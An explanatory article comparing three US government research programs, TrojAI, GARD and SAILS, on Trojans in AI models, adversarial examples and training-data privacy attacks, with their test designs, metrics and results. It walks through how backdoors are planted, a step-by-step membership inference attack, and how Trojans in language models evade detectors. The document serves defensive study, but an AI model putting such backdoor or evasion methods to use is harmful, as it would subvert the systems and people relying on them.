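# TrojAI, GARD and SAILS: three US government programs on AI security compared

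## What was each program meant to defend against?

TrojAI, GARD and SAILS are research programs on the security of machine learning that two US government agencies presented to researchers in the winter of 2018–19. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, planned TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) and SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its older counterpart in the Department of Defense, planned GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). Both agencies work mainly by describing a problem in a public document, called a broad agency announcement (BAA), and paying companies, laboratories and universities to work on it.

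IARPA's draft notice for SAILS, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, lists three weaknesses of machine-learning systems: adversarial examples, training-time attacks and privacy attacks. The three programs roughly divided these weaknesses among them.

### Three attacks on a traffic-sign classifier

A Trojan, also known as a backdoor, is behavior hidden in a model that makes it give a chosen wrong output when a particular trigger appears in the input. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses a model to classify road signs in camera images. An adversary adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labeled "speed limit sign". The model learns to classify ordinary stop signs correctly, but it also learns to classify stop signs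 with yellow squares as speed limit signs. Anyone who knows this can then make the car run through a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

The attacker needs access to the supply chain only once, before delivery, and after that only has to get the trigger in front of the camera. The attacker can alter the training data, or edit the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) while the model is with a vendor or on its way to the buyer. Either way, the model passes its tests, because a competent attacker picks a trigger that almost never appears in test data or normal use. The trigger can also be something the attacker doesn't place. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes a Trojan that causes a model meant to distinguish soldiers from civilians to label anyone with a military patch a civilian.

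An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. The attack happens while the model is in use. The alteration can be static too faint for a human eye to notice, or stickers on a street sign. The harm is the same as with a Trojan, in that the car misreads the sign. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) sorts attackers by how much they know. With white-box access, they have the network and all its weights. With black-box access, they can only send in inputs and observe the outputs. In a blind or "transfer" attack, they cannot do even that, and typically build the deceptive input against another model in the hope that it will also fool the target.

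The attacks on privacy leave the car driving perfectly well. What leaks is the training data. In membership inference the attacker already holds a record, say a photograph of a particular stop sign, and wants to know whether the model's makers trained on it. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), in *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, give the recipe:

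1. The attacker collects similar data and trains a surrogate model on it.
2. The attacker feeds the surrogate some records from its training set and some from outside it, and notes the confidence scores for each. In the slides' illustration a record from the training set gets 0.69, 0.15 and 0.11 for its three likeliest classes, and an outside record gets a flatter 0.42, 0.30 and 0.21.
3. A second model learns to tell the two patterns apart.
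4. The attacker sends the record in question to the real target and passes the scores to the second model, which returns an estimate (in the illustration, 83% for "in the training set").

None of this requires access to the target model's internals. In *Musgrave Ritual*, another Sandia slide deck, Saavedra, Wendt and colleagues (2019) tested the attack on models that classify handwritten digits and letters, giving the attacker only the confidence scores. They concluded that even black-box models are vulnerable. The attack could still work when the attacker had only a noisy copy of the training record.

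Model inversion goes further and reconstructs some representation of the training data. Kegelmeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a face-recognition model that knows ten people. The attacker knows Philip's name but not what he looks like. They start from an image that the model scores at 0.10 for everybody and adjust it until the score for "Philip" reaches 0.85. The result is an averaged likeness of Philip. An attacker with white-box access who knows the values in one internal layer can instead try to recover an exact training image by searching for the input that produces those values.

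An inversion attack on the sign classifier would produce a picture of a stop sign, which reveals nothing secret. That is roughly why privacy attacks got their own program, SAILS, with different examples. These attacks matter when a class is a person or when the data set is itself valuable, and IARPA stressed both in its notice for SAILS.

### What the agencies asked for

| | TrojAI | GARD | SAILS |
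| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | Draft 7 December 2018, final 2 May 2019 | 12 February 2019 | Draft 11 December 2018 |
| Planned run | 24 months | 48 months, with an assumed start of 1 December 2019 | November 2019 to December 2021 |
| Attacks | Trojans | Adversarial examples and data poisoning | Membership inference and model inversion |
| Types of data | Images first, then perhaps audio and text | Still images, plus audio or video | Speech, text and images |

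**TrojAI** was meant to detect Trojans in complete AI models that had already reached the user. The program assumed that supply chain security had failed, because the U.S. Army Research Office, which issued the announcement in partnership with IARPA, found the obvious defenses impractical. These were securing the training data, cleaning it, and protecting the finished model from tampering. Modern data sets can hold a billion crowdsourced items. Many developers also start from a model that somebody else published and adapt it slightly, and a Trojan can survive the adaptation.

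The performers, meaning the research groups the agencies pay, were to write software that takes in a model and returns the probability that it contains a Trojan. The software would get white-box access and perhaps a few clean example inputs. It would not get the training data or logs, a trusted copy of the model for comparison, or a human to look at the results. A real buyer would lack most of these too. The restrictions also ruled out much of the existing research. One published method looked for suspicious clusters in the training data, and another needed to catch an input that already contained the trigger. A third searched for triggers at fixed pixels, which would not work for a yellow square that shifts, tilts and darkens as the car approaches.

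The plan was for a base year and an option year. Work started in 2020, and IARPA extended the program in 2022.

**GARD** had a wider scope. DARPA believed the field was in an arms race in which each defense answered one attack and the next attack got around it. The most promising defense at the time, adversarial training, worked against any attack that made small enough changes to the input, but it was slow, and the changes had to be small by one chosen measure. A model trained to resist faint static over a whole image may still be fooled by a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. DARPA set three objectives: a theory of what makes a system defensible, general defense algorithms based on that theory, and an evaluation framework built on realistic scenarios. It excluded research solely on defenses against specific attacks.

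GARD covered data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. DARPA put poisoning first among the factors that defenses should consider, let each research team choose between poisoning, attacks at the time of use, or both, and encouraged teams to include defenses against backdoors created by poisoning. Backdoor attacks were due to enter the evaluations in the second of three phases. GARD and TrojAI therefore overlapped, and a yellow-square attack on the sign classifier could have come up in either. However, a GARD team could work on the training itself, because DARPA treated the training data and the learning algorithm as parts of the system to protect, whereas a TrojAI team received the model only after training.

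The two documents use "data poisoning" somewhat differently. The Army Research Office used it for cruder sabotage that makes a model generally ineffective, and distinguished Trojans by their precision. DARPA treats poisoning as one way to plant a Trojan, which is the more convenient usage.

Two of DARPA's exclusions matter for the comparison. It left out data theft, privacy and model inversion, on the ground that GARD was about making models misbehave through their inputs. It also left out methods that only detect an attack, because detection "does not fully address the problem". TrojAI, by contrast, asked for a detector and nothing else. I don't think

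 the two positions conflict: a buyer who finds a Trojan can refuse the model, while a car that detects a doctored stop sign still has to decide whether to stop.

### Where TrojAI drew the line between Trojans and adversarial examples

The Army Research Office distinguished Trojans from adversarial examples by intent. A Trojan is a deliberate attack, while an adversarial example exploits an error that arose in the model by itself. The office accepted that adversarial examples can be large, meaningful to a human eye and fairly robust to viewing angle, and that they can then cause the same misclassification as a Trojan, "with the only difference being they are 'natural' instead of manufactured". For example, a TrojAI detector might examine a sign classifier that nobody has tampered with and find a colored patch that makes it classify stop signs as speed limit signs. If the detector reports a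 Trojan, the result is a false positive, even though the patch does cause the misclassification.

The office's reason was that many researchers were already working on adversarial examples, and that solving them would probably leave Trojans in place. It planned to reduce such false positives in several ways. Where possible, the test team would train its models with the latest published techniques against adversarial examples, which make these examples rarer but don't eliminate them. Triggers would have a minimum size and would have to work across viewing angles and lighting conditions. In the first stage, each trigger would be a single-color polygon covering 2% to 25% of the object's surface, and would make the model assign every class of sign to the same wrong class. Fewer accidental flaws would meet all these conditions, though some still could.

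The office also hoped for new scientific findings. Planted and natural errors are both mistakes in the boundary a model draws between two classes, but they may have different shapes. One early study detected simple Trojans because the planted error was more precise than the natural errors around it.

This rule is sensible for an experiment, since the test team knows for certain which models it tampered with. It suits the buyer less well, because the distinction between planted and natural flaws depends on a model's history, which the detector cannot inspect. The announcement's stated purpose was to determine whether a model "can be safely deployed", and a car that runs a stop sign because of a natural flaw is no safer than one that does so because of a planted flaw. Researchers now call these unplanted flaws natural Trojans.

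### SAILS, and whether it ran

IARPA wanted SAILS to establish a "science of security for privacy vulnerabilities" in AI, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA sets proposers day session for two AI related programs*. The program sought ways to build models that developers could trust not to leak sensitive training data under either white-box or black-box attack. Performers could change the training procedure, the model's architecture, or the processing before and after it. They also had to keep the model accurate and fast, which is harder than protecting the data alone.

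Saavedra and colleagues tested PATE, one candidate defense of the time. It splits the sensitive data among many "teacher" models, adds noise to their votes, and uses the noisy votes to train the model that outsiders can query. In their experiments, PATE greatly reduced the success of membership inference.

IARPA took comments on the draft until 31 January 2019, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2018) reported that solicitations would follow early in 2019. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* described a 24-month program in four six-month rounds. IARPA held a joint proposers' day (a briefing for possible bidders) for SAILS and TrojAI on 26 February, as Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019) had announced.

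On 16 April 2019 IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, told a conference about TrojAI and a second program, which would stop anyone from re-creating the faces in a face-recognition model's training data. Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019) does not name the second program, but the description fits SAILS. However, Dixon reportedly expected a draft announcement "later this year", although the SAILS draft had come out four months before the conference. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019), which IARPA reposted on its own website, gives the same schedule. Perhaps IARPA was rewriting the draft, or perhaps Dixon meant the final version. TrojAI's final announcement appeared about two weeks after the conference, but no final announcement for SAILS has come to light.

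Nor has any public record of awards. The available evidence is all of the negative kind, and some of it is weak:

- IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, in a copy archived in December 2020, lists TrojAI but not SAILS, a year after the planned start. Four managers on the list have no program beside their names, however, so it is not a complete inventory.
- The October 2022 site map of IARPA's website has a page for TrojAI and none for SAILS. It has none for HECTOR either, a program that does appear on the 2020 list.
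- Searches for the program's name, which were not exhaustive, turned up no contract notice and no paper that credits SAILS for funding. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) is on exactly the program's subject and did receive IARPA money, but through another program, HIATUS. Since that contract dates from 2022, after SAILS was due to end, it counts for little.

The slides by Kegelmeyer and colleagues have an IARPA title page but do not mention SAILS. Their footers are dated February 2019, nine months before the program was due to begin.

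The program may never have made an award, or it may have made awards without publicizing them. No cancellation notice has surfaced either.

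## How did each program test whether a defense worked?

A test can make a defense look better than it is if the builders fitted the defense to the test, or if the test's attacks are weaker than a real opponent's. TrojAI's designers guarded mainly against the first problem, overfitting, by hiding the test models from the teams building the defenses. GARD's designers were more concerned about weak attacks, and they paid for software that lets anyone attack a defense in many ways.

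### A detector's path through the TrojAI test

Under the U.S. Army Research Office's plan, a performer would pack its Trojan detector into a container, a file that holds a program together with all the software it needs. A separate test and evaluation (T&E) team would then run the detector on sequestered models, which the performers never see. The detector would return the probability that a model contained a Trojan, one model at a time, so it could not compare models to find the unusual ones. Performers could use human judgment while developing a detector, but the finished detector had to work without human help.

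For the first stage, the T&E team would publish 1,000 reference models, labeled as clean or attacked, and hold back 100 test models. Half the models in each set would contain Trojans. Each model would sort images into five classes, and the detector would get 100 clean example images per class. The detector would have 24 hours for the whole test set, or about 14 minutes per model, on fixed hardware with ten processor cores and one graphics card.

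The time limit helped prevent brute-force searches. With unlimited time, a detector could paste every possible polygon onto a stop sign until the model's answer changed. The office also outlined harder stages. Several had 1,000 test models, which left less than a minute and a half for each, and one provided only three reference models, all clean.

The office chose the log score, also known as cross-entropy, to grade the detectors:

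log score = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the detector's probability that the model has a Trojan, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For a Trojaned model, the formula reduces to −ln(p). A forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, while a forecast of 0.1 gives 2.303, about 22 times as much. A forecast of exactly 0 gives an infinite loss.

The goal for each stage was a score halfway between uninformed guessing and a perfect 0. If half the models are Trojaned, a detector with no information does best by answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.693, so the target was 0.347. If only 2% are Trojaned, it should answer 0.02 every time. That scores 3.912 on each Trojaned model and 0.020 on each clean one, an average of 0.098, so the target was 0.049.

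A detector could score 0.347 by classifying about 89% of the models correctly and giving every answer 89% confidence. A detector that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer 99.9% confidence gets almost the same score. The log score depends on both how well a detector tells models apart and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, so similar scores can hide a large difference in accuracy.

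### What changed once TrojAI began

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Performers uploaded their detectors in containers to Google Drive. About every ten minutes, NIST's software checked for new containers, copied each to a virtual machine, cut the network connection, ran the detector and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Keeping the test models at NIST prevented performers from examining them by hand, but it meant running research code without its authors there to fix it, and such code often breaks.

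The first round, in June 2020, followed the plan closely, with 1,000 public models and 100 test models. The T&E team added a holdout set of another 100. Performers could submit roughly every 12 hours, and repeatedly adjusting a detector to raise its score would gradually fit it to the test models, even though performers never saw them. The team compared the test and holdout scores to see how much this had happened.

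Later rounds went beyond traffic signs. The T&E team built 19,264 models in 27 data sets, covering text classification, question answering, object detection, malware detection, agents that navigate small grid worlds, and large language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The data sets do not cover audio, which the office had tentatively planned for a fifth stage. The team also published fewer reference models, as few as 11 in one language-model round in October 2024, to test whether detectors could work without a thousand labeled examples.

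The triggers also became harder to detect. Some worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image, or in one color. To make a model learn the full condition, the team also trained it on correctly labeled images that had the trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong class. Other triggers changed the color of the whole picture, like a photo filter, which defeats a detector that searches for a compact patch.

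However, the tests sometimes contained clues that a careful attacker would not leave. In one language-model round, a trigger phrase was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A poisoned model given the word "mercury" would complete the phrase, because it had seen the phrase so often in training. The team then switched to Trojans with subtler effects, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for a fictional product. All the language-model rounds used fine-tuned versions of published models, because training from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection significantly easier, since a detector can subtract the original weights and inspect the difference.

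Early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5 but too confident or not confident enough, and performers spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities. They also learned to clip the probabilities to limit the log score's penalty for a wrong answer. For instance, a detector that never goes above 0.99 or below 0.01 can't lose more than 4.605 on one model. The program eventually switched its main metric from the log score to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

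ROC-AUC is a sensible way to rank research methods, but after the switch a detector could do well without producing scores that a buyer could interpret. A detector that returns 0.51 for every clean model and 0.52 for every Trojaned one has a perfect ROC-AUC, yet a buyer with a single model and no reference set could not tell whether 0.52 indicated a Trojan. ROC-AUC also doesn't reflect how rare Trojans are. If half of 1,000 models are Trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If 2% are Trojaned, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The office had planned for the 2% case, but roughly half of the models the team built had Trojans, so the program can't have tested it much.

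After the 2022 extension, TrojAI also ran mitigation rounds, in which the performer's software tries to remove a Trojan. NIST hands the software a model without revealing whether it is poisoned, perhaps with a few data samples, and gets a repaired model back. NIST then runs the repaired model on both clean and triggered inputs and computes a score that the program named Fidelity:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

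If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, Fidelity is 0.80 × 90/95, or 0.76. Software that does nothing gets 0. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A repair that ruins the model can therefore still get a Fidelity above 0, because the model can score 25% by guessing. One entry on the October 2024 leaderboard had an average MMLU score of 25% and a Fidelity of 0.30.

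### GARD's testbed

DARPA barred any organization from winning awards for both building defenses and building the test. One contractor would write a testbed, and a government evaluator would use it to test the defenses. The evaluator would also devise the scenarios, each specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. At least one scenario per phase had to take place in the physical world.

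DARPA proposed two main metrics. Let N be a model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. Then:

- Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) = (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the defense restores.
- Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) = (M − P) / (B − P), the gain relative to what the baseline restores.

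For images, the DFOM targets for the three phases were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, and the DIBD targets were 1.3, 2 and 3. For sound and video, the last DIBD target was 100. A defense will rarely restore more accuracy than the attack took away, so a DIBD of 100 is realistic only if the baseline restores 1% or less of the lost accuracy. Reaching that target therefore depended largely on how poorly the baseline performed.

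GARD's testbed is Armory. A user writes a configuration file that specifies the data, model, attack and defense, and the software runs the evaluation and saves the results. Attacks and defenses use the format of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library from IBM, so a user can swap one attack for another without changing anything else. According to DARPA (2021), ART began outside GARD, and the program added data sets and evaluation methods to it. ART also has tools for privacy attacks, which GARD did not cover.

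One of the scenarios in Armory's *Scenarios* involves a system that classifies overhead images into 45 types of scene, with a human operator who glances at the pictures at most. The evaluation runs as follows:

1. The model classifies the unaltered test images, and gets 93% right.
2. The attack computes a "universal" perturbation, a single faint pattern that should cause errors on any image. The attacker can therefore prepare it in advance. A person should not notice it at a quick glance.
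3. The model classifies the images with the pattern added, and accuracy falls to 6%.
4. The baseline defense, JPEG compression, processes the altered images before the model sees them. Accuracy recovers to 40%. On unaltered images, the defense costs one percentage point.

The scenario's metrics also include the accuracy for each class, the computation needed for attack and defense, and the size of the alteration. By DARPA's formula, the DFOM is (40 − 6) / (93 − 6), or 0.39. So ordinary image compression would meet the first-phase target, at least against this attack.

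Compression does not help against a second attack, a visible patch covering up to a quarter of the image. Accuracy is 23% without compression and 21% with it. The DIBD also does not work as a measure here, because B − P is negative. A new defense that brought accuracy back to 80% would get a DIBD of −28.5.

Results on video vary just as much. Video compression raised the accuracy of an action-recognition model from 0% to 81% against a mild version of one attack, but from 0% to only 3% against another, which draws a border around each frame. Because the attacks are interchangeable, testers can easily find out whether a defense that works against one fails against another.

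Armory also covers the yellow-square attack from the traffic-sign example, with the trigger on between 1% and 30% of the training images of one class. The defender receives this data and an untrained model, and typically tries to filter out the poisoned images before or during training. Armory's *Poisoning* sets out four main metrics:

- accuracy on all clean test images
- accuracy on clean images of the class under attack
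- accuracy on all test images when that class carries the trigger
- the attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class

A good defense lowers the attack success rate without reducing accuracy on clean images. Other metrics measure whether the filter also removes images that are merely unusual. TrojAI has no equivalent of these metrics because its detectors are never given the training data.

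### Why the attacker must know the defense

In the overhead-image test, the attacker computed the pattern against the undefended model and ignored the compression. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and so probably much of the pattern. An attacker who knows this can compress the image at every step of the search and keep only the changes that survive. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. JPEG compression helps only against attackers who don't account for it, so the 40% figure is not a reliable measure of security.

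A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every alteration the attacker is allowed to make. Testers cannot check every alteration, so they run an attack, which searches for one that makes the model misclassify the input. If the search fails, a stronger attack may still succeed, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

A fixed set of test inputs is the weakest test of a defense because it typically contains one alteration per image, chosen before the defense existed. It can show that a defense is bad, but not that it is good. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, describes evaluations without adaptive attackers as "of very limited utility". How much the attacker should know depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts a spam filter, whose attackers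 have no direct access to the model, with a self-driving car's vision system, where the worst case matters.

Two of GARD's data sets differ in whether an attacker can adapt to a new defense. APRICOT contains over 1,000 photographs of scenes with printed adversarial patches, which are meant to make an object detector see something that isn't there. Using physical patches is an advantage, but nobody can redesign them in response to a new defense. Its successor, DAPRICOT, has green screens in place of the patches. The attacker computes a new patch, and software renders it into the photograph with the right lighting. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the strongest attack succeeded 99% of the time, with and without JPEG compression.

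DARPA also published a set of practice defenses from Google Research so that researchers can learn to find flaws. The defenses represent common ideas, and all are known to be broken. Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager at the time, compared the approach to cryptography, where open attempts to break a system have improved the technology.

However, DARPA relied exclusively on published attacks in GARD and did not let performers invent new ones for their research. Testers could adapt a published attack to a scenario, and many of Armory's scenarios call for adaptive attacks, but breaking a defense may require a new idea. A good GARD result therefore means that a defense withstood the attacks known at the time, as tuned by one team of testers. GARD's advantage is that anyone can download the tools and try stronger attacks.

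TrojAI had a similar problem. Hiding the test models keeps performers from tuning their detectors to the test, but it doesn't show how the detectors would do against an attacker who adapts to them. The U.S. Army Research Office did not fund new Trojans designed to evade detection, though the T&E team could use published ones. The team sometimes chose its attacks with detectors in mind. For a round on Android malware, it first tried existing detection methods and found that the best one had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of attack.

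Within a round, though, the models stayed the same while the detectors improved. A high score is good evidence that a detector works on unseen models built by the same process, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a Trojan from an attacker who has a copy of the detector and keeps changing the Trojan until the model passes. Such an attacker is quite plausible, because the office wanted performers to publish their detectors' source code.

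### The plan for SAILS

SAILS may never have run, and only its planned scoring is on record. IARPA intended to compare each defense with state-of-the-art baselines and test it against published privacy attacks, in both white-box and black-box settings. It also planned to limit how much a defense could reduce a model's accuracy and speed. This limit is essential because a model that gives everyone the same answer leaks nothing but is useless. The plan had the same weakness as GARD's, since a model that resists every published attack may still leak its data to a new one.

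### The designs side by side

| | TrojAI | GARD | SAILS (planned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is tested | Software that detects Trojans in finished models, and later software that removes them | Defenses for a model or its training process | Ways of building models that don't leak training data |
| Who plays the attacker | The T&E team, which plants the Trojans before each round | The evaluators, with published attacks that they can adapt | Testers with published attacks |
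| What is hidden from performers | The test and holdout models and their triggers | Little: mainly the substitute model or data for some black-box attacks | Unknown |
| Metric | Log score, then ROC-AUC; Fidelity for removal | Accuracy under attack, DFOM and DIBD; attack success rate for backdoors | Privacy protection relative to baselines, with limits on lost accuracy and speed |
| What was made public | Reference models, leaderboard and test software | Armory, additions to ART, APRICOT and the practice defenses | No tools or results have surfaced |

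## What did the programs find?

TrojAI's researchers found that software can usually detect a Trojaned model if the software's developers have studied many other models built in the same way. They found no reliable way to detect Trojans in large language models, and no way to be sure that a Trojan has been removed. GARD's results are spread across many papers, and no results from SAILS have been found.

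### Two ways to find a Trojan

Weight analysis treats a model as a collection of numbers and doesn't run it. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the usual procedure has three steps:

1. The team takes the labeled reference models and computes summary figures for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and how widely the weights spread.
2. It trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the figures of clean models from those of Trojaned ones.
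3. It computes the same figures for an unknown model, and the classifier returns a probability.

The yellow-square attack helps explain why a Trojan leaves a trace. Suppose a model must classify every sign with the square as a speed limit sign, including stop signs and yield signs. A team at the University of California San Diego found that the final layer of a model with a Trojan tends to have unusually large positive weights for the attacker's chosen class, which a standard outlier test can detect.

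*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier directly to the weights rather than to summary figures. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99. In the February 2023 object-detection round, no version scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing.

Neurons have no natural order, so two models can do the same job with their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign models trained from random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of TrojAI sign classifier. TrojAI's models typically started from published weights, so a weight's position probably carried useful information that sorting destroyed, though buyers can't count on having it.

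Weight analysis is fast, and one team's software often finished a whole round in 10 to 20 minutes. But the method needs reference models, tends to get worse as models grow, and gives the buyer a probability without supporting evidence.

Trigger inversion provides evidence, because it tries to reconstruct the trigger:

1. The software takes some clean images, say of stop signs, and picks a class that an attacker might want, say speed limit signs.
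2. It adds a trial patch to the images and calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to make the wrong answer more likely.
3. It adjusts the patch and repeats the calculation many times, while keeping the patch small.
4. It does the same for other classes. If a small patch switches nearly every image to one class, the model probably has a Trojan.

The main problem is the time it takes to search every class. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, focuses mostly on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. Object detectors are even harder to scan because the software must also consider where in the picture the trigger goes. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN narrowed the search and finished in a few hundred seconds.

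Text needs a different approach because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. The team's PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words. On 3,839 language models, it had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

### Scores and blind spots

TrojAI's target in the early rounds was a log score of about 0.347, where lower is better. Several detectors met it:

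| Round | Task of the models | ROC-AUC | Log score | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.30 | Purdue |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.90 | 0.32 | Purdue |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.94 | 0.26 | Purdue |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.28 | Purdue |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | 0.28 | SRI International |
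| August 2024 | Windows malware detection | 0.72 | 0.67 | Average of five selected detectors |
| October 2024 | Large language models | Below 0.6 | Above 1.0 | All submissions |

The August 2024 detectors barely beat uninformed guessing, which scores 0.693. The October 2024 detectors did worse than guessing, so they often assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

Detectors with good average scores can also do badly on particular kinds of model. The test team examined 25 of the better detectors from a January 2022 language round, which had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88. They classified only 32% of models correctly when the trigger was a phrase and the model's job was to pick out names in a text, compared with 86% of all other models.

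Some triggers that look hard to find, such as photo filters, turned out to be easy. In the September 2022 image round, detectors did markedly better on Trojaned models with filter triggers than on those without them. The test team warns against reading too much into such patterns because its models cover a tiny fraction of the possible configurations, about 300 of some 900 million in one round.

### How well the detectors transferred

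To measure overfitting, the test team ran the detectors from each of three successive image rounds on the models from the other rounds. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. The detectors from the Purdue team's group transferred better with each round, though still imperfectly.

The team also compared scores on the public reference models with scores on the hidden ones. Some early submissions to the February 2021 round did very well on the public models and badly on the hidden ones, so they had largely memorized the examples. However, the submissions the team examined did not score much better on the test models than on the holdout models, which suggests that performers had not fitted their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

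Transfer between kinds of AI was weaker. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that each new domain took the teams significant work. Methods could fail to transfer even between two image tasks. One SRI method, which looks at how a model's weights would respond to suspicious inputs, had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers but 0.51 on the February 2023 object detectors. One exception was an SRI detector for agents that navigate a small grid world, which scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a randomized version, without any tuning.

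Combining detectors helped a great deal. In the December 2020 round, the best single submission had a log score of 0.300 on the test models (lower is better). A combination of 17 detectors from three teams scored 0.148 on holdout models, and a selection of five did almost as well. The teams' detectors evidently made different mistakes. A buyer could also combine detectors, but would need labeled models to fit the combination.

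None of these results involve an attacker who adapts to the detector. The best evidence on such attackers comes from researchers at Indiana University Bloomington who studied why trigger inversion works. They noticed that a Trojaned model's output often changes little when its trigger changes slightly, which makes the trigger easier for a gradual search to find. They then built Trojans without this property, and these evaded gradient-based detectors while remaining effective. So a good score for trigger inversion depends partly on how attackers built the Trojans it was tested on.

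### Why language models remain unsolved

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", which is hard to reconcile with a perfect ROC-AUC in the April 2024 round. What that round tested probably explains the discrepancy.

The Purdue team's detector for the round, BAIT, looked for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Training a model to recite a fixed sentence ties each word closely to the words before it, so BAIT tried every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. If the model continued from one of them with unusual certainty, even without the trigger, BAIT reported a Trojan. SRI's detector similarly measured how much more likely a piece of text became once the model had seen the words before it, and flagged extreme cases as memorized.

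Both had a perfect ROC-AUC, but the round had only 12 models. If six were Trojaned, random scores would rank all six above the clean models about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The small number matters more because it limited the round's variety. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 125 models in another test, but the attacks there also aimed at fixed outputs.

A Trojan can make a model condescending, for instance, in different words each time, which leaves no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover. This may be why detection collapsed in October 2024, after the test team moved to subtler effects. The trigger can be just as hard to find, since an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

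### Removing a Trojan

A buyer who has paid for a large model may prefer to repair it. One TrojAI method, SEAM, retrains the model on randomly labeled data until it loses both the Trojan and the ability to do its intended task, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correctly labeled examples. Other methods prune suspicious neurons or blur the input to destroy the trigger.

The best image result in the final report came from SRI software. It compares a network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects activity that looks wrong. With the software running, triggers worked 7% of the time, and the Trojaned models kept 96% accuracy on clean images. The report gives the software's Fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. But the software leaves the Trojan in the weights, has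 to keep running alongside the model, and depends on suitable reference images. In a separate experiment, triggers worked 18% of the time with reference images from the right domain and 29% with images from elsewhere.

Repairs worked much less well on language models. The top entry on the October 2024 leaderboard had a Fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after the repair. The 0.52 overstates how well the entry repaired Trojaned models, because the average also includes clean ones. The program counts every clean model as free of its Trojan, so software that does nothing scores 1 on clean models and 0 on Trojaned ones. The leaderboard's averages imply that about four in seven models were Trojaned. If the top entry scored close to 1 on the clean models, its Fidelity on the Trojaned ones was below 0.2.

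Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a trojan as an unsolved scientific problem. A repair can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Natural Trojans

The U.S. Army Research Office distinguished Trojans from adversarial examples by intent, which a detector cannot observe. TrojAI's test team later studied the practical consequences.

In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were misclassified as Trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models had often received more adversarial training than the other clean models, although the office had planned to use such training to reduce false alarms. The pattern did not appear in every round, and the analysis did not establish that the training caused the errors. Dropping adversarial training would probably not help, because the Purdue team had found that natural triggers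 were common in models trained without it.

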